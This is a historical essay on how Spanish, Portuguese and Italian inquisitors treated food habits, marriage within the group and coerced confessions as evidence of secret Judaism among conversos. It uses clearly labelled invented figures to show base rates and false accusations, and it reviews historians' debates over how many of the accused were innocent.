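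His servants testified in his defence. Pedro de Arévalo said that he ate everything an Old Christian would, including bacon. Juan de Pedrosa, who did the cooking, said that his master had him cook on Saturdays and that he bought the food in the market and at the public butcher's. The butcher Alonso García had eaten with him many times, and the fishmonger Mateo Sánchez had sold him river eels and watched him eat them. Neighbours, friends and two priests gave similar evidence.

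González Pintado had a weaker answer to a prosecution witness who said that his household removed the fat from its meat and cleaned it thoroughly. He admitted that he had the meat washed, but said that it came from the butcher bloody and dirty and that he had picked up cleanly habits at court. His ninth question asked the witnesses to confirm that he did not do it in order to Judaize. Only Pedrosa answered. He tried to help by saying that his master ate the meat clean or dirty, however it was cooked, but this undermined the claim about cleanly habits. Allan observes that no one could know for certain why González Pintado wanted his meat washed.

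The second point was the food he sent on Fridays to a relative of his wife. A neighbour's former servant said it was cooked for the relative to eat on Saturday. He did not deny sending something, but said it was shrimp buns. If that was true, it was a good answer, since an observant Jew would not eat shrimp.

On 23 February 1484, the day María González went to the stake, he confessed to everything after months in prison. The judges decided that he had confessed only to escape the penalty, declared him an unrepentant heretic and handed him over for execution.

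The court appears to have counted Jewish practices against the defendant without counting Christian ones in his favour, and it is hard to find anything it accepted as evidence of innocence. Allan argues that the inquisitors condemned such defendants because they relied on practice alone and ignored intention. That fits the court's treatment of the washed meat but not the verdict as a whole, because if practice had decided the case, the eels should have counted strongly in his favour.

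A judge could have defended this up to a point. A man may eat eels in front of a fishmonger and still buy special meat from Alfonso de Ferrera, and no defence witness could swear that the defendant had never bought any. But a judge who reasons like that has to ask what evidence could have cleared the defendant. Politics may also have mattered. Nine years earlier, the conversos of Ciudad Real had backed Ferdinand and Isabella's rivals in a civil war, and Allan thinks revenge influenced the choice of early defendants, many of them prominent townsmen.

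### The trial of Lucía Núñez

Nearly 140 years later, the tribunal at Valladolid tried Lucía Núñez, a woman from Portugal who lived in the town of Benavente, for putting on clean chemises on Saturdays. Two women had reported this to the inquisitor Pedro Muñoz, who toured the Oviedo area in 1619 and 1620. The judges considered the report on 5 March 1620 and shelved it.

The Suprema asked to see the papers. In August 1621 it told the tribunal to arrest her and seize her property, and on 30 October she entered the secret prison. At her first hearing the inquisitors asked, as they asked everyone, whether she knew why she was there. She said it must be because she changed her linen on Fridays and Saturdays. She explained that she changed it every day for cleanliness, especially when she was breastfeeding, and that she had not known it was an offence. She had been born in Portugal, but her parents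 were both Castilians and Old Christians.

Her correct guess at the charge was weak evidence of guilt, though a suspicious judge could have used it against her. Anyone who had listened to a detailed edict of faith knew that clean linen on Saturday was listed as a sign of Judaism. Her explanation was better than most because other people could check it. A neighbour or a laundress would know whether she changed her chemise every day, and if she did, wearing a clean one on Saturday was not evidence of secret Judaism.

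The inquisitors took her through the regular stages of a trial and found nothing else against her. On 15 March 1622 they voted to acquit her and return her property, and she went free the next day, after nearly five months in prison.

This court counted the absence of other evidence in the defendant's favour, which the judges at Ciudad Real had not done for González Pintado. Its view of her explanation is less clear. The judges may have believed her about the daily washing, or they may have given more weight to her Old Christian parents. If her parents had been conversos, her reason for changing her chemise would have been just as good, but she might have had more trouble convincing anyone.

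### Eating with the mouth and not the heart

Inquisitors in Italy often accepted that a person could eat like a believer without being one. In *The Inquisitor at the Table*, Dursteler (2023) studied Christians who had converted to Islam, often as captives, and later returned and appeared before the Roman Inquisition. They admitted eating meat on Fridays and in Lent, as Muslims did, but many said they had never believed in Islam. A Venetian soldier whose captors had threatened to roast him on a spit said he had converted "with my mouth, and not my heart".

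The inquisitors' manuals told them to distrust such stories. One manual held that these people were heretics in the eyes of the Church, which judges by outward acts, and that fear was no excuse. In practice, from the last decades of the sixteenth century, inquisitors largely accepted what the returning captives said and readmitted them to the Church through a fairly routine procedure. They could also be lenient with native Catholics. An anonymous Italian guide from the seventeenth century noted that officials often set aside reports of people eating meat on fast days, because the person was ill or had lost track of the Church's complicated calendar.

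The Italian inquisitors' acceptance of the captives' stories does not show that they could tell what a person believed. The stories were so similar that Dursteler suspects some of the phrases came from a standard formula. The Church wanted the captives back, and believing them made it easier for others to return. The captives also had an obvious innocent explanation for what they ate, since a slave eats what his master gives him. A converso's childhood could explain his habits just as well, but he could not use the captives' excuse, because saying that his family had accepted Christianity with the mouth and not the heart meant confessing to the crime.

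The captives' cases also show how readily people changed what they ate to suit their company. Giovanni Mangiali, a Greek who had spent fourteen years as a Muslim, told inquisitors in Naples in 1605 that he refused pork in front of Turks and ate it when he was alone with Christians. A secret Jew in Castile who feared his cook had reason to hang a ham in the kitchen and be seen eating some of it. Odoardo Gomez, a Spanish merchant accused of secret Judaism in Venice, declared in 1555 that his whole household ate pork, rabbit and hare, but a careful secret Jew could have said the same. Eating pork was weaker evidence of Christian belief the more widely people knew that inquisitors looked for a dislike of it.

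Francesco Gomes, the Ribiera family's bookkeeper and a witness against Gaspar Ribiera, had noticed that the family sometimes ate nothing until evening. One day he called at the house just after the usual dinner hour, and a boy told him that they had all gone out to eat. Gomes knew that they never ate out, so he asked a Jew whether it was a Jewish fast day, and the man said it was. A family might skip a meal for many reasons, but few would also lead them to do it on a Jewish fast day and have the boy lie about it.

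## Marriage and ancestry as evidence of secret Judaism

Alonso de Espina, a fifteenth-century Franciscan friar who wrote against secret Jews, listed twenty-five offences that he thought common among them. According to Allan, one was marriage to first-degree relatives. Taken literally, that would mean siblings, whom Jewish law also forbids to marry, so Espina probably meant first cousins, or an uncle and his niece. Jewish law allows both matches, while the Church allowed them only with an official exemption, called a dispensation.

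Many Old Christians also complained that conversos married only one another. Chuecas Saldías (2018) warns in *Hijas de la nación portuguesa* that historians use "endogamy", or marriage within a group, in at least three senses. Some mean marriage between blood relatives who both keep the Law of Moses. Others mean any marriage between two New Christians, whether or not they Judaize, and others mean marriage between people of the same nationality, such as Portuguese migrants in Spanish America. A neighbour could often tell that a couple were cousins, or both Portuguese, but not whether they shared a secret faith.

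### What the courts did with marriages

The surviving evidence suggests that tribunals treated ancestry as a ground for suspicion but did not normally charge people over their marriages. The customs in the Mexican edict of 1650, as Sokol summarises them, cover birth and death but not marriage. The offences that Allan quotes from the early edicts concern food and the Sabbath. A court could hardly have charged two baptised people with marrying in church, and cousins broke no rule if they had a dispensation.

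Ancestry, by contrast, came up in every trial. In Lima in the 1630s the inquisitors asked Mencía de Luna, a merchant's niece from Seville, about her "caste and lineage". She replied that her family were all Old Christians. They told her everyone knew her family were New Christians, and that she had denied it to avoid saying she was a Jew. She died under torture in September 1638.

Her answer was false. Chuecas Saldías identified her uncle as a man whom several witnesses had accused of Judaizing before the Portuguese tribunal at Évora between 1579 and 1584. But a sincere Catholic with the same uncle would have had just as much reason to lie about him, so the lie was poor evidence of what she believed.

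Marriage came up in the trials through reported conversations. A witness told the Lima tribunal about a conversation in the street of the merchants in about 1635, with Manuel Bautista Pérez, a leading Portuguese resident, present. Someone there was surprised that a New Christian had made a marriage tie with a person "of another nation", and said that the man must not be in the know. According to the trial record, this meant that he must not be a Judaizer. In a case before the tribunal at Cartagena de Indias, in what is now Colombia, a New Christian testified that another had asked him how, as a New Christian, he could have married an Old Christian.

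The Lima court took these remarks to connect the choice of spouse with religion. If it was right, they were better evidence than any wedding, but the connection comes from the court's interpretation. Chuecas Saldías points out that "nation" mixed ideas of rank, descent, culture and religion with a tie to Portugal, so a man could be surprised that his friend married outside their circle without thinking about the Law of Moses.

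### Why conversos married conversos

Old Christian families had strong reasons to refuse a converso son-in-law. During a revolt against the conversos of Toledo in 1449, the rebels barred them from public office. *Matrimonio versus 'estatutos de limpieza de sangre' en la España moderna* (Bel Bravo, 2009) reports that most specialists regard this decree as Spain's first *purity-of-blood statute*, a rule that excluded people with Jewish or Muslim ancestors. Military and religious orders, city councils, cathedral chapters, colleges and confraternities adopted similar rules, and *Pure Blood Statutes in Sixteenth Century Toledo* dates their wider spread to the years after 1520. An Old Christian who let his daughter marry a converso might therefore disqualify his grandchildren from a cathedral post or a college. Some places banned mixed marriages outright.

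Even so, many conversos and Old Christians married each other. A letter of 1449 claimed that most of the powerful families of Castile and Aragon had married into converso families. Genealogical pamphlets later attributed Jewish ancestors to almost everyone of note, including King Ferdinand, the inquisitor Tomás de Torquemada and Espina himself. The pamphlets are unreliable about individuals, but they would have made little sense in a country where the two groups never married. Wealthy, high-ranking conversos could probably make marriages that a converso shoemaker could not.

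Property and trade gave families other reasons to stay close. A marriage between cousins could keep a dowry in the family. Merchants who traded over long distances dealt with strangers too, but they often relied on kin, and a son-in-law was easier to keep in touch with than a stranger. In 1594, for instance, Álvaro González de Luna, a merchant in what is now Bolivia, authorised his cousin Gonzalo in the mining city of Potosí to collect debts for him.

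Migrants of many faiths also marry people from home. In 1643 the authorities in Buenos Aires registered the city's Portuguese residents, often recording the origin of the men's wives. Chuecas Saldías found that 34 percent of the wives had two Portuguese parents and another 9 percent had one. The authorities had not registered these men for Judaizing, and Chuecas Saldías thinks it evident that most Portuguese migrants did not Judaize.

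Finally, New Christians might marry each other because they feared what an outsider would report. Sincere Catholics could have this fear as well as secret Jews, since a woman who cleaned meat as her mother had could expect fewer questions from a husband whose mother had done the same. But marrying within the group did not make anyone safe. Mencía de Luna told the Lima court to disregard anything her New Christian husband might have said against her because, she said, he hated her and had tried to poison her. Her sister Mayor confessed to discussing the Law of Moses with her sister, daughter, brother-in-law and son-in-law, but said she had not discussed it with her own husband, also a New Christian, because they were not on speaking terms. She may have been protecting him, but if she was telling the truth, the marriage played no part in her religious life.

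### How exclusion became evidence

Between 1601 and 1616 the cathedral of Tuy in Galicia, near the Portuguese border, gathered testimony in support of a purity-of-blood statute, partly to keep the Coronels, a converso family, out of its salaried clerical posts. A witness complained that the descendants of Jews who had come from Portugal always married one another, never mixed with Old Christians, and would search as far as Lisbon for a spouse.

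He was probably right about the Coronels, who often married relatives. Members of the family had even bought the right to sell papal dispensations for such marriages, which made it easier to arrange their own. The right would hardly have been worth buying unless other couples in the area wanted dispensations too. But he gave this evidence in support of a statute that would give Old Christian families one more reason not to marry Coronels. If the cathedral adopted it, the next witness could complain with even more reason that the family married only among themselves.

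The same circularity could arise without a statute. Suspicion made Old Christians avoid conversos, so conversos married one another, and their neighbours then took the marriages as a sign that they had something to hide. A converso could not easily avoid this by behaving differently, because a mixed marriage needed the consent of an Old Christian. In that respect marriage was worse evidence than food, since a converso who wanted to look Catholic could eat bacon without anyone else's consent.

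Some contemporaries criticised the purity rules. Bel Bravo describes a friar, G. de la Cruz, who blamed the statutes for celibacy, emigration and a divided society. In 1624 the count-duke of Olivares, chief minister of Spain, called it strange that God forgave every sin while society waited until the seventh generation to forgive. A year later he argued that the rules were creating potential enemies of the state. Some conversos may still not have wanted to marry out. Bel Bravo thinks that New Christians worked as hard as Old Christians to stay separate, and that marriages between the two groups integrated them against the wishes of both.

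### The families condemned in Lima

On 23 January 1639 the Lima tribunal punished 63 people for Judaizing, 61 of them men. Chuecas Saldías took their names from an account printed the following year and tried to find out whom the men had married. Since prisoners often hid their relatives' origins, he checked their statements against parish registers, travel permits and the files of Portuguese tribunals.

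Only about 20 percent of the men had ever married. The account describes another 51 percent as single and says nothing about the rest, who were probably single too. He discusses thirteen wives:

| Status of the wife | Number | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| New Christian | 8 | Six belonged to two families |
| Old Christian, according to the documents | 3 | He doubts at least one of the three |
| Unknown | 2 | One has no recorded name |

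He concludes that only one of the condemned men certainly married an Old Christian, and that the others married New Christians or women of uncertain origin. But the documents identify only eight of the thirteen wives as New Christians, so between eight and twelve of the marriages were within the group, depending on how many of the doubtful wives were New Christians.

The doubtful wives also show how hard it was to establish ancestry. Historians had always called Isabel de Otáñez, who married the physician Francisco Maldonado de Silva, an Old Christian. Chuecas Saldías found the permit for her voyage to America at age nine, in which three witnesses said she had been left on a doorstep in Seville as a baby. They might have been covering up an illegitimate birth. Either way, nobody could have proved that she had no Jewish ancestors, though Chuecas Saldías is confident that she was not a Judaizer.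 Even the wife he accepts as an Old Christian came from a town where, according to another historian, most people were conversos who vouched for one another's Old Christian descent.

The sample of thirteen wives is small, six of them come from two families, and all were married to men whom the court condemned. To learn whether marriage within the group distinguished Judaizers from other New Christians, we would need to know how often New Christians with no Jewish belief married one another, and the list does not show that. Tribunal procedure may also have increased the number of related couples on the list, because prisoners under pressure to name accomplices could most easily name their in-laws, although some refused. Pérez wrote in code to his wife's brother-in-law about protecting their wives. Both men died at the stake, and neither wife appeared before the tribunal.

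The Buenos Aires register does not fill the gap, because it counts Portuguese parents rather than New Christian ones and mixes sincere Catholics with any secret Jews who had escaped notice. In Buenos Aires, 80 percent of the registered Portuguese were married, almost the reverse of the Lima figure. Chuecas Saldías suggests that the Lima men stayed single partly because Judaizers wanted New Christian wives and could not find enough of them in America. That is possible, but many of the men were merchants or sailors, who by his own account were often single anyway. If marrying a New Christian and staying single both count as signs of a preference for New Christian wives, nearly every man would appear to have that preference.

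### The Chuetas of Majorca

Majorca has a much longer record of marriage within the group, most of it from after the religious motive had gone. The island's Jews converted between 1391 and 1435, and some families continued to practise Judaism in secret. The Inquisition held its last *autos de fe* against them in 1691. Their descendants, whom other Majorcans called *Chuetas*, kept none of the religion after the seventeenth century, according to *Middle eastern genetic legacy in the paternal and maternal gene pools* (Ferragut, Ramon and colleagues, 2020). Yet they rarely married other Majorcans until well into the twentieth century.

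Neighbours recognised Majorca's Xuetes by fifteen surnames, all of which appeared in the Inquisition's sentences of the late seventeenth century. Some of the names are common elsewhere in Spain and have nothing to do with Judaism there. The stigma weakened only when tourism brought in newcomers who did not know what the names meant to Majorcans.

Genetic evidence supports the account that Chuetas married among themselves. Ferragut and colleagues compared the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, in 100 Chueta men and 46 other Majorcan men. About 63 percent of the other Majorcans belonged to the male line most common in western Europe, but only 4 percent of the Chuetas did. The team also found signs of some mixing.

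DNA can show who had children with whom but not what they believed, so the claim that the religion disappeared rests on historical evidence. If that claim is right, Chuetas kept marrying one another for some 250 years without a secret faith to protect. Treating their marriages as a sign of Judaism in Palma in 1900 would then have been wrong in nearly every case. This shows how high the false-positive rate could go, but it does not give the rate for Castile in 1480, where exclusion was less complete.

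### Why marriage tells a court less than a meal

Unlike refusing pork, marrying a converso is mainly evidence of which group someone belongs to. That group passed on both the faith and the customs, so a child with two converso parents was more likely than a child with one to learn the Law of Moses, but also more likely to grow up eating the Friday stew without knowing its purpose.

Suppose that in one town 10 percent of conversos with converso spouses are secret Jews who keep the Sabbath customs, and another 60 percent keep the customs from habit. Among conversos with Old Christian spouses, the figures are 2 percent and 12 percent. Secret belief is then five times as common in the first group, so a judge who knows only whom a woman married has reason to be more suspicious if her husband is a converso. If he also learns that she keeps the Sabbath custom of putting on clean linen every Saturday,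 the chance that she is a secret Jew is 10 in 70 with a converso husband and 2 in 14 with an Old Christian husband, which is one in seven either way. Her marriage no longer affects the estimate, because having a converso husband makes both explanations for the linen, secret belief and habit, five times as likely.

In real communities, which would have been less uniform, marriage could still have been informative if secret Jews chose converso spouses more consistently than other conversos from equally traditional homes did. They had a motive to do so, since it is hard to fast in secret or bake unleavened bread while living with a hostile spouse. Conversos who kept such customs only out of habit could manage with a spouse who tolerated them.

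A change of belief after the wedding would have weakened the evidence further. Bel Bravo describes Catalina Correa of Baeza in Andalusia, who drew Portuguese newcomers of Jewish descent into secret observance from 1616. Manuel Gutiérrez and his wife Isabel López began to practise in 1617, and another couple joined the following year. Gutiérrez and López were already married and had the same ancestors before they met her circle, so neither fact could show that their practice had changed.

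### Belmonte and Bragança

The best case for taking marriage seriously as evidence comes from Belmonte, a small town in central Portugal where secret Jewish practice survived into the twentieth century. *Portuguese crypto-Jews* (Nogueiro, Teixeira and colleagues, 2015), a review of the genetic research, describes clear signs of long inbreeding in the community. Thirty people there had only two maternal lines between them, and 93 percent belonged to the same one. The community also has an inherited eye disease that seems to have arisen there between 200 and 500 years ago.

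Marrying within the community very probably helped the religion last. Parents who both knew the prayers could teach them at home, and a community with few outsiders in its kitchens had fewer people to hide from. Bel Bravo also thinks that conversos' strong preference for marrying one another in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries helped preserve Judaism.

But marrying relatives was not the only way to preserve secret Judaism. Secret Jewish communities also survived in the Bragança district, in north-east Portugal, and their descendants still have a strong sense of Jewish identity. Nogueiro and colleagues report 45 distinct maternally inherited DNA sequences among 57 people there, and signs of mixing with other Portuguese. The communities may have begun with more varied ancestors or exchanged spouses between towns, but the genetic data do not show which. Marriage between cousins would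 have been a better clue to secret Judaism in Belmonte than in Bragança.

Geneticists also know of both places because a Jewish identity survived there. If conversos in another Portuguese town had married their cousins for three centuries but forgotten the Law of Moses, their descendants would have had no reason to volunteer for a study of secret Jews.

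## How many of the accused were innocent

Nobody counted how many conversos avoided pork out of habit, so the easiest way to see how well avoiding pork could identify secret Jews is to imagine a town, using made-up figures. "Innocent" here means only innocent of the charge, since secret Jews had done nothing wrong either.

Suppose a town has 1,000 converso households, and 100 of them secretly keep the Law of Moses. Ninety percent of those 100 avoid pork, and the rest eat it, perhaps to avoid suspicion. Of the 900 households with no Jewish belief, 30 percent also avoid pork, because they dislike it or never learned to cook it. An inquisitor who accuses every household that avoids pork will accuse 90 that are secretly observant and 270 that are not.

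He accuses 270 of the 900 innocent households, so his false-positive rate is 30 percent. Those 270 make up 75 percent of the 360 households he accuses. He could truthfully say that his test clears 70 percent of innocent households, even though most of his accusations are wrong.

If *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

share of wrong accusations = *f*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

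The top line is the share of the town's households that he accuses wrongly, and the bottom line is the share that he accuses in total.

If only the base rate changes, so that 600 of the 1,000 households are secretly observant, the inquisitor accuses 540 of them and 120 of the other 400. About 18 percent of his accusations are wrong. Avoiding pork is an equally good sign in both towns, with a likelihood ratio of 3 (90 percent divided by 30 percent). But even if an inquisitor in each town applied the test with the same care, the share of accusations that were wrong would be about four times as high in one town as in the other.

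### Adding a second sign

Tribunals rarely relied on one custom. Suppose the inquisitor in the first town accuses only households that both avoid pork and put on clean linen on Saturdays, and that both signs have the same hit rate and false-positive rate. Suppose also that the signs are independent given belief, so observant households that avoid pork are no more likely than other observant households to change their linen on Saturday, and the same holds among innocent households. He then accuses 81 observant households (90 percent of 90) and 81 innocent ones (30 percent of 270), so half of his accusations are wrong. Requiring a third sign of the same kind would leave about 73 observant households and 24 innocent ones, so a quarter of his accusations would be wrong.

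The improvement from adding a second sign depends on the two signs being independent, and household customs usually were not. If a single upbringing produces both habits, the 270 innocent households that avoid pork are the same 270 that change their linen on Saturday. If the 90 observant households also keep both customs, the second sign picks out the same 360 households as the first, and 75 percent of the accusations are still wrong. A list of ten customs can look more convincing, but if all ten were learned together in the same way, it would be no more accurate.

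Real customs would have fallen in between. Suppose 80 percent of the innocent households that avoid pork also change their linen on Saturday, while the observant households behave as in the independent case. The inquisitor then accuses 81 observant households and 216 innocent ones, so 73 percent of his accusations are wrong, and the second sign has hardly reduced his error rate.

### Comparing conversos with Old Christians

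Suppose the inquisitor checks his sign before using it. He visits Old Christian families and finds that only 2 percent of them avoid pork. Dividing 90 percent by 2 percent gives him a likelihood ratio of 45 instead of 3.

He now expects to accuse only 18 of the 900 innocent converso households, which would make one accusation in six wrong. He actually accuses 270 of them, so three in four accusations are wrong. His survey may have been accurate, but its 2 percent figure applies to Old Christians. He is accusing people from converso families, where avoiding pork is 15 times as common among the innocent.

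No inquisitor is known to have made this calculation. To use the right reference group, an inquisitor would have needed to identify sincerely Catholic converso families by evidence other than their customs.

### The dispute over the number of secret Jews

The invented towns show why the base rate of secret Judaism matters, and historians have argued for decades about what it actually was. *Yerushalmi and the Conversos* (Rustow, 2014) sets out the two sides. Yitzhak Baer, Haim Beinart, Israel Révah and Yosef Hayim Yerushalmi held that many conversos did practise Judaism and that historians can learn about it from trial records. Benzion Netanyahu, Ellis Rivkin and António José Saraiva doubted both claims. Hardly anyone now believes that the Inquisition invented secret Judaism entirely, so the argument is mostly about how common it was.

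Révah and Yerushalmi relied heavily on the secrecy of the records. Inquisitors wrote them for other inquisitors, and nobody else could read them until the nineteenth century. Yerushalmi argued that if the Judaizing in them was a fiction, inquisitors from Chile to Goa would have had to deceive one another for three centuries. He also pointed out that the notaries did not make the witnesses' stories agree or hide the judges' doubts.

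This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the court forged its records, but a much weaker one to anyone who suspects that defendants lied, because a notary can accurately record a false confession. Yerushalmi knew this, and thought the danger of false denunciations and confessions under torture was a reason to read the archive carefully, not to discard it.

Netanyahu began with Hebrew sources instead. *Old & New Christians*, Commentary's review of his later book on the origins of the Inquisition, summarises his argument. Rabbis grew more sceptical of the conversos over the fifteenth century, until most rabbis treated them as gentiles. Netanyahu concluded that by the middle of the century the overwhelming majority of conversos were real Christians, and that racial hatred, more than concern about Judaizing, drove the Inquisition. He seemed to accept a claim from that time that Toledo had only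 ten Judaizers, though he allowed that there might have been 50 or 100.

The court at Toledo reconciled thousands of conversos in 1486. If that estimate still held and the city had no more than 100 secret Jews, at least 95 percent of those reconciled were innocent, even if they numbered only 2,000. But the estimate was a generation old by then, and Netanyahu himself accepted that some pockets of Judaism existed in the 1460s and 1470s.

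Rabbinic rulings are also a poor way to count believers, as one of Rustow's examples shows. In about 1610 a converso couple left Portugal and began to live openly as Jews. The husband died childless. Under Jewish law his widow could not remarry until his brother either married her or released her in a ceremony, but the brother was living as a Christian in Portugal and would not leave. Three rabbis freed her to remarry by ruling that the brother was not a Jew. Yom Tov Sahalon of Safed disagreed, because the ruling would cast doubt on the Jewishness of every converso in Portugal. The widow remarried anyway, and Sahalon then found a way to permit the marriage. Netanyahu took the three rabbis' ruling as evidence that Portugal's conversos had become irreversibly Christian, but the rabbis made it to free a widow and had not counted how many conversos were still believing Jews.

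Norman Roth, another historian who thought most conversos were sincere Christians, also relied on Jewish sources. Koren's *Reconsidering Converso History* (2019) found misquotations, wrong attributions and mistranslations in both men's use of these sources. Koren also argued that they drew on too few rulings, ignored some rabbis' agendas, and treated legal codes and answers to particular cases as equally good guides to what an author thought. These criticisms weaken the case for a very low base rate of secret Judaism, but they do not show that the rate was higher.

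For Portugal, the sceptical case comes mainly from *The Marrano Factory* (Saraiva, 2001), the English edition of a book first published in 1969. Saraiva argued that nearly all of the roughly 40,000 New Christians whom the tribunals tried between 1540 and 1765 were ordinary or devout Catholics. He thought the court was attacking a rising merchant class and produced Judaizers instead of finding them. His translators, Herman Salomon and I. S. D. Sassoon, describe two later studies of single tribunals. By their account, António Borges Coelho's work on Évora leaves little doubt that most of the people sentenced there for Judaizing knew nothing of Jewish practice, while Elvira Cunha de Azevedo Mea's work on Coimbra presents the inquisitors as struggling to hold back a growing number of Judaizers. The two tribunals may have had different populations, but it is at least as likely that the two historians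 read similar records differently.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Commentary* gives the example of a converso who passes up a ship out of Spain one day and attends a Passover meal the next. A rabbi might call him a willing Christian because he stayed, while a historian would probably count him as a secret Jew. The reviewer thinks that many conversos were partly Jewish and partly Christian, and that often no clear line existed. Yerushalmi's account of their religion also allowed for a wide range, from people who were barely aware of having Jewish ancestors to people who would die for the Law of Moses. A historian who counts everyone in that range as a secret Jew will get a higher base rate, and a smaller share of wrong accusations, than one who counts only the strictly observant.

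### Why a confession could not settle the question

A court that convicted people because they avoided pork cannot use those convictions to show that avoiding pork is a good sign of secret Judaism. To test the sign, it would need another way to know who was a secret Jew. Confession seems the obvious candidate. Dedieu and Knutsen explain that confession mattered so much in heresy trials because it was the only direct way to learn what a person thought, but that it was never certain proof, since people who were not heretics could confess.

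Defendants had strong reason to confess, even if they were innocent. Inquisitors told each defendant that if she confessed the truth, her case would be handled as quickly and mercifully as possible, and that otherwise "justice will be done." A *negativo*, a defendant who kept denying a charge that the court considered proved, faced burning. Suppose that under this pressure 80 percent of secret Jews and 70 percent of innocent defendants would confess (these numbers are also invented). A confession would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so the court would learn almost nothing from it about whether the defendant was a secret Jew.

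Saraiva's translators estimate that at least 1,200 people died in Portugal between 1536 and 1767 because they denied the charge or, after first denying it, made a confession that the court thought incomplete. Some of them must have been secret Jews protecting relatives or hoping for an acquittal. But a devout Catholic could save her life only by lying under oath, whereas a secret Jew could do so by telling the truth. Innocent people may therefore have been more common among those who died denying the charge than among those who confessed and lived.

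The clearest evidence of belief comes from a much smaller group, the people who went to the stake in Portugal declaring that they believed in the Law of Moses. The translators put their number at about 200, with a question mark. These people had nothing worldly to gain by saying so. But their declarations show only what they believed when they died, and they might have come to believe it in prison.

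People who left for countries where Jews could live openly are another source of evidence, because they no longer had to satisfy an inquisitor. Fernando Cardoso was born in Portugal to New Christian parents and became a physician at the royal court in Madrid. In 1648 he left for Italy, where he took the name Isaac, lived openly as a Jew and later wrote a defence of Judaism. The Spanish Inquisition never tried him, although the royal chronicler Rodrigo Méndez Silva told his inquisitors under torture that Cardoso had persuaded him to follow the Law of Moses. Cardoso's later life makes it much easier to believe that he tried to persuade Méndez Silva, but it doesn't show whether he succeeded.

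An emigrant's open practice of Judaism also doesn't prove that he had been a secret Jew all along. Saraiva's book opens with a story from Pantaleão de Aveiro, a Franciscan friar who in 1593 published an account of his journey to the Holy Land. A young man from Lagos, in southern Portugal, told the friar that he had always been a very good Christian until he saw the Inquisition arrest his father and have him strangled and burned as a Judaizer. The young man said he then adopted Judaism at once and fled to Turkey.

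### The de Mora family of Quintanar

The historian Charles Amiel proposed a more careful use of testimony, separating people who chose to speak from those who had no choice. He was studying the de Mora family, who lived in and around Quintanar de la Orden in New Castile and whom the Inquisition prosecuted between 1588 and 1600. Amiel counted 100 victims, including people tried after their deaths.

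Salomon's *Spanish Marranism Re-examined* quotes Amiel's distinction between voluntary and coerced denouncers. Voluntary denouncers were free to go to the Inquisition or stay at home. Coerced denouncers had been summoned or imprisoned, or knew that officials were coming for them, and could hope to survive only by making every denunciation the court expected. The case began with about fifty declarations, some voluntary and some from people whom earlier witnesses had named. The imprisoned relatives then denounced one another, and their statements far outweighed everything outsiders had said.

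Amiel still believed that the family practised Judaism and that the archives are reliable if historians read them critically. Salomon objects that Amiel ignores his own warning, because he treats as fact every Jewish observance that the prisoners confessed or reported. Salomon adds that historians who do this have adopted both the inquisitors' definition of secret Judaism and their belief that it was real.

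Salomon's objection is hard to answer where the prisoners' statements are the only evidence. Forty relatives who describe the same fast may not be forty independent pieces of evidence. If they faced the same questions from the same judges and could save themselves in the same way, their agreement may have had a single cause, as with the pork and the linen in the invented town. The objection applies less to people who came forward freely, although a grudge or an edict could still have influenced them.

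Some testimony is difficult to explain as habit. In an earlier case at Quintanar, Juana de la Serna told the inquisitors in 1491 about her dead mother-in-law, Elvira Sánchez, who had converted at about the age of forty. During a drought, the town's Jews had carried the scroll of the Law through the streets to pray for rain. Juana said that Sánchez had knelt, kissed the scroll and told her and the servants to do the same. When Sánchez quarrelled with her husband, she used to complain that he had made her turn Christian and say how good her old Law had been. If Juana was telling the truth, Sánchez's attachment to Judaism went beyond cooking habits. But Juana was recalling events from about thirty years before, and Sánchez was no longer alive to dispute her account.

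### Learning Judaism from the edicts

The edicts of faith described Jewish customs, so a frightened Catholic who had heard one could describe them as well as a secret Jew could. It was therefore unsafe to trust a detailed confession more than a vague one on the grounds that an innocent person would not know what to confess.

Prisoners also passed on what they had learned. In 1735 António Nunes Ribeiro Sanches, himself a New Christian, pointed out that generations of people had been interrogated. Although the court swore them to secrecy, they must have told relatives and friends which "Jewish actions" it expected to hear about, including some that the edicts did not list. According to Saraiva's translators, defendants who confessed more prayers and practices and named more accomplices, preferably close relatives, could expect a quicker release and a lighter penance. Families therefore made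 up prayers before a trial, memorized them and recited them to the inquisitors.

The edicts may also have taught real secret Jews some of what they could no longer learn from rabbis and books. Rustow notes that they had other sources too. They could read the Old Testament, and Yerushalmi showed that professing Jews still entered Spain and Portugal, sometimes secretly and sometimes with official permission.

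A confession that closely matched an edict could therefore come from someone who had always kept the customs it listed, a believer in Judaism who had learned them from the edict, or a Catholic who had memorised the right answers. Real Jewish prayers that were not in any edict seem to be better evidence, although the translators think New Christians may have picked up some of these from Jewish communities in Italy, Hamburg or Amsterdam to use in false confessions.

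Luís da Cunha, an eighteenth-century Portuguese nobleman, wrote that a friar who worked for the Inquisition used to joke that Lisbon had one building where officials made coins out of metal and another where they made Jews out of Christians.

### Rome asks to see the files

The most serious outside attempt to check the Portuguese court's verdicts began after New Christians complained to Rome about its methods. Pope Clement X suspended the tribunals in 1674. In 1678 his successor, Innocent XI, demanded a few complete case files so his officials could see how the judges had reached their decisions. The inquisitors resisted for about three years. The tribunals resumed work in 1681, after Rome had received a few files.

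The request for files was sensible, but a handful could not have shown how often the court was wrong, especially if the inquisitors had any say in which ones to send. Even a large random sample would only have shown whether the judges followed their own rules and whether the evidence in the file supported the verdict. A reader in Rome was no better able than the judge in Lisbon to recognise a false confession that the notary had recorded correctly.

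*A fé dos juízes*, a history of the Portuguese Inquisition through its judges' careers and disagreements, finds that in generation after generation several inquisitors stopped believing that their methods of judging heresy worked. Their dissatisfaction contributed to the reforms of the 1770s. Inquisitors knew the procedure better than anyone, so their doubts are good evidence that it was unreliable, but not of how often it failed.

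### Counting acquittals and suspended cases

Historians now have far better figures on verdicts. An earlier count, which Ereticopedia reports, covered 44,674 Spanish trials from 1540 to 1700 and found 1,604 death sentences. The court carried out 826 of these on living people and 778 on effigies. These figures are incomplete, though writers have often treated them as complete. The Early Modern Inquisition Database, the collection of about 100,000 trials that Dedieu and Knutsen used, replaced them with new records made from the original documents.

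In a study of more than 67,000 trials before the Spanish Inquisition, Knutsen found over 2,500 formal acquittals (about 4 percent) and more than 6,600 suspended cases (about 10 percent). Nearly 2,100 other trials have no known outcome. Acquittals and suspensions together make up about 14 percent of the trials, but that is not necessarily the share of the accused who were innocent.

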